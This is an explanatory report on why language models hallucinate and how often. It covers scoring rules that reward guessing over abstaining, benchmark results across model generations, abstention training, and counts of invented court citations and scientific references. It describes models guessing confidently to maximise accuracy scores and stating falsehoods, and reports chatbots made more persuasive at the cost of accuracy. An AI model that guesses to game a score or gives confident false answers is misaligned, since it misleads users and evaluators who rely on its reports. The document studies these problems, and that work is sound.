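Suppose a data set has ten statements about birthdays. Eight give Einstein's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different obscure person. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements about people who appear only once, is 20%. Alan Turing found that this rate also estimates how often the next example will be new, since if many items have appeared only once, there are probably many that haven't appeared yet. About 20% of further birthday questions should therefore concern people the model has never encountered. If it guesses a date for each of them, it will be wrong 364 times in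 365, so its overall error rate will be about 20%.

Ten examples are far too few for the theorem, which subtracts allowances for chance and for lucky guesses. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 19% for a billion examples and about 8% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the data and, for people it has not seen, either guesses at random or abstains as often as real text does. Its error rate is only about 20%, so with plenty of data the theorem's lower limit is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

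The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, depends on treating the missing birthdays as if they were picked at random after training. This is valid because training reveals nothing about them, so no training method can prepare a model for those dates.

The result fits some familiar patterns. For example, models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the data repeat them so often. But the result does not fully explain why models invent references, a notorious kind of hallucination, since books and articles are usually mentioned several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse place to store titles than a database.

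### Why grading rewards guesses

Later training should teach a model to say "I don't know" about the obscure birthday. When it doesn't, Kalai and colleagues largely blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests measure accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its grading instructions could still favour an answer with factual errors over "I don't know".

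Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on only 20.8%, because it declined to answer most questions. Measured by accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave more than three times as many false answers.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a different rule. Each question tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, a guess scores on average

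p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version mistakenly gives 2, which the Nature version corrects.) A model that is 60% sure gains 0.6 points on average from being right and loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from being wrong, so guessing scores −0.6 on average and the model does better to abstain. At 90% confidence, a guess scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, so the model should answer. Setting t to zero removes the penalty and leaves ordinary accuracy grading.

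### Open rubrics

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. The Nature version adds what Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, in which the question itself states how the grader will score mistakes and abstentions. Without this, developers would have to agree on one penalty for every mistake, although an invented acronym matters much less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Stating the penalty also lets testers try several values and see whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues want to add open rubrics to the popular benchmarks because few developers pay attention to separate hallucination tests.

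They tested the idea on four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions and a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced errors but also accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject the remedy. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the remedy raised all four scores, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

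This is decent evidence that accuracy grading discourages a useful remedy. It is weaker evidence that open rubrics would produce better models, since the experiment didn't train any models under the new rules. Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers also wasn't enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. They were too confident, and a rule about when to guess works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Users also rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers.

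Customers may not welcome the change either. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. If that holds generally, a company that fixes the problem could lose business to one that doesn't.

### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) is much more pessimistic and calls hallucination mathematically inevitable. It collects several proofs, and the best known comes from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024).

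Xu and colleagues use diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. They number every model and every possible question, then define the right answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. This makes every model wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, they choose the right answer to question 100 so that it differs from the answers of all the first 100 models, and follow the same rule for every other question. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and on every question after it.

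Mohsin and colleagues try to prove the same result with a different formula, but theirs tests each model only once, so Xu and colleagues' version is more reliable. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses a similar construction to find a "nemesis" query for each model.

These proofs are valid, but their "truth" is a function constructed to contradict the models and has no connection with chemistry or history. In Xu and colleagues' proof for a list of models, a computer program could compute this function, so a program with all the right answers exists but isn't on the list. The proofs establish that no model would be right in every conceivable world, but this doesn't imply that models must make mistakes about drug doses in the real one.

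The proof also assumes that each question has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a failure unless it is that output. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they add that any model that answers a question from outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world. This is true but not very worrying, since a calculator would also be wrong in a world where 3 + 8 made 12. Their theorem covers only models that learn from examples of questions and answers, so they exempt models that receive outside knowledge, for instance from a database or a web search, which many current chatbots can run.

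Mohsin and colleagues give a less artificial argument, based on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a model had to answer "stops" or "runs forever" each time and made only finitely many mistakes. Someone could list those mistakes, correct them by hand, and so obtain the program that Turing proved impossible. The model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. But this holds only if the model has to pick one of those two answers. A system that ran the program for an hour, then answered "stops" if it had stopped and "I don't know" otherwise, would never be wrong.

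The remaining arguments concern size. A finite model can't store unlimited unrelated facts, and the number of examples needed to learn such facts grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. These arguments, too, show a limit on what a model can learn, but they don't show that it must give false answers about the rest.

Even a model that has to answer every question could make mistakes very rarely. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out that an infinite set of questions can have a very small probability of being asked. For example, a model might fail on every question more than a million words long. There are infinitely many such questions, but hardly anyone will ask one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with a suitable training method and enough good data, the probability of error can be made arbitrarily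 close to zero. Their result assumes some knowledge of how long users' questions tend to be, and the data required could be far more than anyone will ever have. Even so, it shows that a model that fails on infinitely many questions may still err rarely enough to be useful.

### The price of abstaining

Abstention has drawbacks too, and Imamura proves one of them. In ordinary arithmetic with addition and multiplication, some statements have a proof from the standard axioms, some have a disproof, and some have neither. Imamura uses a classical theorem to show that no computer program can answer "yes" to everything provable and "no" to everything disprovable while always giving some reply, such as "I don't know", to the rest. A program that always replies and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that do have a proof or a disproof.

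The limit doesn't apply to every subject. For arithmetic with addition alone, a program can in principle determine whether each statement is true or false. Imamura also stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often a real model will err or need to abstain.

At the other extreme, a system that answers only a few questions can easily avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues describe one combining a calculator with a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and abstaining on everything else. Such a system disproves the claim that hallucination is unavoidable, but hardly anyone would pay for it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain", but that accuracy will never reach 100% because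 some questions have no available answer.

### A condition that developers could meet

Developers could therefore never meet a demand that models answer every question correctly before anyone works on AGI. A demand that models give no false answers would be too easy to meet, since a company could already do so with a model that always abstains.

A sensible condition would limit confident errors and require the model to answer a reasonable share of questions. For example, a regulator might allow a chatbot that advises on drug doses one wrong answer in 10,000 and require it to answer nine questions in ten. None of these theorems rules out meeting such a condition for a well-defined set of questions. They also don't show that any existing model could meet it, and the overconfidence of the four models in the SimpleQA experiment suggests that it would be hard.

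Whether eliminating a hallucination requires a more capable model depends on the error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Better reasoning fixed that mistake, but it can't reveal a stranger's birthday, so the model has to look the date up or abstain. OpenAI lists the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucinations among "common misconceptions". This weakens the case for pursuing AGI to cure hallucination, but it does little to support a halt, since developers can change how they grade abstentions while building larger models.

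## Benchmark tests of whether stronger models hallucinate less

The theorems do not show how often real models state falsehoods, or whether more capable models do so less often. The answer affects whether halting AGI work would limit this harm or preserve it.

The most informative test is AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. It counts wrong answers separately from questions a model declines to answer, and the company has run it on successive generations of models since November 2025.

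### How the test works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative published sources, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy. Each has one short answer that only an expert would be likely to know. For a question on the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, for example, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong. A second AI model marks the answers. The models under test have no web search or other tools, and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

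The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Partial answers and abstentions count as 0. Under the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a penalty of 1 point, a guess raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models when the test came out.

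Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partial or abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, rather than how often it is wrong overall. A model that got 98 of 100 questions right and the other two wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

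### The first year of results

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of just 4.8. It got 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong. GPT-5 got slightly more right, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which means it got about 49% wrong and scored about −10.

By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 79% right and a score of 67. The difference implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Those 12 were about 57% of the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly, and that share is its hallucination rate. Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower rate, 48%. The newer model gave far fewer wrong answers because it could answer far more questions correctly, but it was at least as likely to guess when it couldn't.

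The two sets of results are not strictly comparable. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions, dropping those that had become too easy and 600 published ones that developers could have used for training. It also added new questions and corrected flawed ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the revision is unlikely to explain the improvement. The top score on the old version had already risen to 44 by the autumn of 2026, when GPT-6 Astra led the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Fable 5.2's score is also for a product rather than a single model, because Anthropic's set-up passes requests that trigger a safety filter to another Claude model.

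These results are evidence against O'Hara and Hall's fear that new models would absorb the errors of old ones. If these errors outweighed other improvements, accuracy on factual questions should have fallen, but it roughly doubled. The errors could still be lowering accuracy, but by less than better filtering or larger models raise it.

### Knowing more and guessing less

The table lists seven models in order of release, with approximate results per 100 questions. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from Artificial Analysis' accuracy figures and either the score or the hallucination rate. Only Fable 5.2 took the revised test.

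| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 41 | 5 | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

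The most useful comparison is between Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the test came out, mainly because it answered more questions correctly than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. But it hardly ever declined a question. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* puts its accuracy at 54% and its hallucination rate at 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, at 55% on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, but gave roughly half as many wrong answers because it declined far more often.

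Anthropic's models, by contrast, hallucinated more between June and September 2026. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, which combines tests of coding, science and office work. But on AA-Omniscience it gave about two more right answers and about two more wrong ones per 100 questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) said the two effects cancelled out. Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rose too, to 50%, because it answered more often when it was unsure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

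Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the current leaderboard, at about 4%. Next is LFM3-1.7B, at 8%, a model with only 1.7 billion adjustable numbers. On the old version of the test, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had a rate of 1%. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, it observed that accuracy rises strongly with size among models whose weights are public, so these two small models probably know few of the answers. They rarely state falsehoods because they usually decline to answer. This fits OpenAI's point that avoiding hallucination doesn't require a large model.

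More capable models tend to know more, but their willingness to abstain seems to depend on a separate choice in training. The leaderboard can't prove this because companies rarely disclose everything they changed between two models, but the two Gemini results are hard to explain any other way.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable questions and on questions that had no answer or lacked their supporting text. Just before each reply, they measured inside the model how strongly it leaned towards answering rather than abstaining. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this measure identified the answerable one about 81% of the time on average. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

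Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small group of components, typically about 5% of the model. Those that favour answering act early, and those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small add-on program that read these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did. This suggests that models already contain some of the information they need to hallucinate less. Nguyen and colleagues go further and call hallucination a failure of control rather than of knowledge, which is too sweeping because a question with no answer is different from one whose answer the model has never learned.

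This result is mixed for the harms-first view. Halting capability work would give up the reduction in errors that comes from broader knowledge, but developers could still train existing models to abstain.

### Training models to abstain

Most popular tests reward guessing, so an obvious remedy is to reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tried this on two small models, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams with "I don't know" as an extra option. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point, and the reward for abstaining varied. If that reward is 0.3, a model should answer only when it is more than 65% sure, because at 65% a guess earns 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 points on average.

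With this reward, the larger model, Qwen-3-4B, answered 10.3% of the questions wrong, down from 32.5%. But its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, because it declined to answer 41% of the questions. It lost almost one right answer for every wrong one it avoided.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience, training would raise the model's score from 35 to about 38, but the untrained model did equally well when allowed to abstain. With a penalty of 3 points, the untrained model would score about −17 even if allowed to abstain, and the trained model about 17. Training would therefore be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but probably not for a pub quiz. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, so small differences in their results mean little.

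The smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, responded to the same reward by declining every question. This is the best policy for a model that is right less than half the time and can't tell which of its answers are good. On open-ended maths problems, however, it never abstained, even after training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already tries sometimes, and this model almost never tried saying "I don't know". Jha, Mahajan and colleagues addressed this by first training it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced 30% of the correct answers. Its wrong answers then fell from 50% to 26%, and its right answers from 50% to 35%.

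Another approach leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate checker to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The checker learned from 8,000 of the model's earlier answers, each marked right or wrong. It then estimated the chance that a new answer was right and showed the answer only if that chance exceeded a threshold, set at 65% in one test and 85% in another.

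Averaged over the two tests, the original model gave about 45 right and 34 wrong answers per 100 questions when its instructions only stated the required confidence. A simple filter, which asked the model whether its own answer was true and corrected for its overconfidence, left about 16 right and 5 wrong. The trained checker also left about 5 wrong answers but kept 26 right ones, though it still removed about two-fifths of the original model's right answers.

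Terven and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. It made the model much more cautious, but none of the variations they compared produced a consistent gain, and even the best scored below the simple filter. They trained three versions of the checker in under two hours on a single machine.

The checker did badly on a second set of factual questions, NQ-Open. It let through only about 10% of the answers, and 43% of those were wrong, so always abstaining would have scored better. This was partly because the marking required an exact match and rejected some valid answers. But when Terven and colleagues corrected a sample of the marks, they still found no clear advantage over always abstaining. So a company can't assume that a model trained to be cautious about trivia will also be cautious about medicine.

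### Search and legal research tools

AA-Omniscience doesn't allow web search, so its scores measure a model's memory rather than the accuracy of a chatbot that can look things up. Memory still matters when search is available, because a model relies on it to choose search terms. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", where the context makes clear that the user means Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. A model that hasn't learned the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. A model can also mislead users by misreporting the results of a good search.

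Legal research tools can hallucinate even when they retrieve real cases and statutes before answering. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in these tools. Retrieval can prevent a tool from inventing a case, but the tool may still attribute a false quotation to a real case or misstate what the court decided. A lawyer may find those errors harder to spot because the case exists.

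The article predates the models of 2026, so its figures are a poor guide to current tools. They also don't measure how much retrieval helped, which would require testing the same model with and without the documents. The figures aren't comparable with the hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience either, because those rates exclude every question that a model answered correctly.

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, is a newer and stricter test. It has 120 tasks across 24 areas of law, in which models read case documents and produce work such as memos and deposition summaries. Three AI judges mark each piece of work, and a single material hallucination reduces the mark to zero, which is closer to what a client would expect. But a model can also fail a task by leaving something out, so the pass rate doesn't measure how often models hallucinate.

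### From test questions to everyday use

Fable 5.2 got about 13% of its answers wrong on AA-Omniscience (12 out of 91), counting only answers that were either right or wrong. Someone asking for a recipe or the capital of France should expect a much lower error rate, because Artificial Analysis chose questions that were difficult for leading models.

Other features of the test make models look better than they might in ordinary use. Each question is clear and has one answer, whereas real users leave out details or build a false assumption into the question. The instructions encourage models to abstain, and few users think to ask for that. A long report may also require hundreds of factual statements, so a model that gets one in a hundred wrong will probably make at least one mistake.

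No benchmark measures what people do with an answer, either. A lawyer who checks a hallucinated citation and deletes it loses a few minutes, but if nobody checks, it may end up in a court filing.

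## Counts of errors and low-quality content in everyday use

Testers choose the questions in benchmarks, so to find out how often errors occur in practice, researchers have examined court rulings, the reference lists of scientific papers, samples of the web and chatbots' answers about the news. Some of these counts include cases without errors, so readers can calculate an error rate. Others, such as the well-known count of invented court citations, include only failures.

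### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits of AI answers about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated the answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing and context. Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Significant sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of the answers had significant inaccuracies.

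The 45% figure includes true answers with missing sources or too little background, so it isn't a hallucination rate. Gemini raised it a lot because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 24% or less for each of the other three assistants. Many of the inaccurate claims were out of date rather than invented. In late May, more than five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope, although Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

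The audit may make chatbots look worse than they would to an ordinary user. The prompts asked for the broadcaster's own material where possible, which gave the assistants more chances to misattribute something. The journalists also rated how chatbots treated their own employers' work, and the EBU wants publishers to have more control over that work. Nobody rated summaries by human writers in the same way, so the audit has no human baseline.

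The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. The share of answers with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237). The share with significant inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance in samples of this size. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the progress. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times and its accuracy didn't improve, while Gemini's rate of significant inaccuracies fell from 46% to 25%. Across the whole audit, the assistants refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round, and they got many of the questions they attempted wrong.

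These results describe models that are now well over a year old. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but a July article in Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still relied on the 2025 figures. In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes newer audits by other researchers, in which chatbots could get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. The rate of factual errors could fall without such failures becoming less common.

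### Invented citations in court

In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked for the rulings, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The case, Mata v. Avianca, was widely reported, and many people assumed it would deter other lawyers from doing the same.

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, also includes a few cases where AI use was only alleged. News coverage linked from the database put the total at 160 in July 2025. It was 712 by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the database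 itself showed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. The latest figure, from 23 November, is 2,334, which Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, took from an interview with Charlotin.

Better detection explains some of this rise. Charlotin relies on referrals and targeted searches. He gave four or five interviews a week in the first six months, so more people knew where to send a case. Judges and opposing lawyers also have more reason to look up a suspicious citation than they did in 2023. The database covers American cases better because US court records are easier to get. Of the roughly 1,300 cases in April 2026, 800 came from US courts, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*.

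But detection is unlikely to explain all of it. About 90% of the 712 rulings dated from 2025, even though Charlotin could also search for older ones, and a judge who caught an invented case after Mata v. Avianca would probably have mentioned it. Use of AI also grew sharply. Researchers at Stanford compared civil complaints in four American state courts with filings known to contain AI hallucinations. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara in 2026. The database alone can't separate the two explanations, because nobody knows how many invented citations judges missed in either period.

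The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, which would fit the benchmark results.

The decline is less certain than it looks. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 rulings from earlier years. The database held only about 712 rulings at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found roughly 230 of the older ones, about a quarter, after that. If he finds late cases from 2026 at a similar rate, they could erase the 19% drop between the first and third quarters. The fourth-quarter count is lower still, but that quarter also has the most cases left to find.

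Most of the people caught don't have a lawyer. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks British cases, recorded his 100th in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), he provisionally classes 64% as involving people or companies representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. His list includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that the percentages don't show which group makes more errors. Still, a person without a lawyer is badly placed to check a citation and can face serious consequences. In one early case in Charlotin's database, a court in Maine dismissed such a person's complaint and imposed legal costs.

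Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." But Lee writes that he was wrong to expect better technology to have solved most of the problem by now. Charlotin is right that 2,334 rulings are few compared with the millions of cases courts handle each year. However, the figure is a minimum because it covers only invented citations that a judge noticed and wrote about.

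### Invented references in science

Scientific papers provide a better test of whether errors have increased, because researchers can run the same check on papers from before and after ChatGPT. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

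Zhao and colleagues searched scholarly databases for the title of each reference, then removed non-academic sources and looked up what remained in Google Scholar. Some real references never match because of typing errors or obscure journals, so they didn't label any single reference as invented. They measured the share of unmatched references before language models came into wide use, when it was fairly stable, and counted only the later increase above that level.

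By August 2025, the increase amounted to 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly holds social science and law papers. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Better detection can't explain the increase, since the same check covered every year. Fields and papers with more signs of AI writing also had more invented references.

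The steepest growth began in mid-2024, while models were improving. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this was when AI tools began to search for literature and write reference lists on their own. Their data end in August 2025, so they can't show whether 2026 models have reversed the trend.

Most of the affected papers contain only one or a few invented references. This suggests that careless use is widespread and that a few fraudulent authors are not the main cause. Invented references are also easier to miss when most of the list is real. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv papers that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

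Some of these references now have their own entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. A researcher who looks one up there may conclude that it exists, so Google Scholar gradually becomes less useful for catching these errors. The study may understate the problem because it doesn't cover citations of real papers for claims those papers never made.

### The volume of AI-made material

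Estimates of how much of the web is AI-made depend on software that predicts whether a machine wrote a text. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing is unusually hard to classify because so much of it is standard wording, but the result is a good reason to distrust any raw figure from a detector.

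The most careful estimate corrects for these mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If it flags 26% of a sample, the true share is (26 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 25%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this correction and adjusts for the mix of pages in the sample. It estimates that about one in four pages that automated programs could collect in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (range 22.9% to 24.4%), and that the share is growing faster each year.

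The marketing firm Graphite found a higher figure and a different trend in a random sample of 55,400 English-language articles and lists published between January 2020 and March 2026. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), mainly AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. The share has stayed at about half since early 2025.

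The two results are mostly consistent, because Graphite counted only new articles and the other estimate covers every page in the crawl. If half of all new articles are AI-made, the share among all pages will keep rising for years as new pages accumulate. But a constant share of new articles doesn't explain why the overall growth is speeding up. Other kinds of page, such as product descriptions, may be catching up, and the higher estimate for recent pages may partly reflect human writers who use AI to edit.

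Both figures count AI text of any quality, including carefully checked translations, so they give an upper limit on how much AI slop there could be on the web. The true amount may be far lower. The figures also leave out worthless articles written by people, and they count a page that nobody opens the same as one with a million readers.

Evidence on video is much weaker. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that in May 2025, four of the ten YouTube channels with the most subscribers used AI-generated material in every video. Ten top channels don't represent YouTube as a whole, and some of them showed signs of inflated audience figures. Still, the result suggests that AI-made video can reach very large audiences, which a count of web pages can't show. In July 2025, YouTube announced stricter guidelines on mass-produced and repetitive videos.

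From 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), describes the limit as a temporary response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were receiving more papers with little substance. Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

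A per-person limit can't do much if the growth comes from more people submitting. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that newcomers account for some of the growth. About a third of senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had never published before. Not all of the growth is slop, since AI also helps researchers finish good papers sooner. But moderators have to look at every submission, good or bad, and their time doesn't increase in proportion.

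### Falsehoods in elections

Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections, which many people had expected AI-made falsehoods to disrupt. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive cases, they thought people could have made similar material cheaply without AI. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around major elections that year.

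These findings are reassuring about 2024 but not conclusive. WIRED's database contains only cases that somebody noticed, and fact-checkers see a small part of what circulates. Convincing fake video has also become much easier to make since 2024. Even a complete count of deepfakes wouldn't show how many votes they changed, because nobody can observe how people would have voted without them.

Experiments that measure persuasion directly have produced more worrying results. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. The chatbots changed opinions, and the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer who wanted influence would therefore have had a reason to accept more falsehoods in this setting. However,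 the participants had agreed to take part, while a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. The evidence so far supports concern about future elections more than the claim that AI has already decided one.

### Why errors can rise while models improve

For mistakes that the user didn't intend, three quantities determine how many go on to mislead someone:

unchecked errors = error rate × number of answers × share left unchecked

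A better model reduces only the number of errors per answer. In the table's hypothetical example, a chatbot's successor makes half as many errors per answer but is used four times as much, so total errors double.

| Situation | Error rate | Answers | Left unchecked | Unchecked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 1 million | 75% | 75,000 |
| New model, four times the use | 5% | 4 million | 75% | 150,000 |
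| New model, and users check less | 5% | 4 million | 90% | 180,000 |
| Old model, four times the use | 10% | 4 million | 75% | 300,000 |

Each answer from the new model is half as likely to be wrong, but the number of unchecked errors doubles. The developer can therefore be right to report progress even as courts and editors correctly report a growing problem. Correct answers also rise from 900,000 to 3.8 million, so the increase in errors doesn't by itself mean that people are worse off.

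Use doesn't have to rise dramatically to cancel out a modest gain in accuracy, as a rough example from news shows. In the BBC's comparison, the share of answers with significant inaccuracies fell by about a fifth. But the share of people who get news from chatbots rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute survey described in Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). Together, these changes would mean about 15% more inaccurate answers, even if each person asks no more questions than before. The periods don't match exactly, and newer models may have improved by more.

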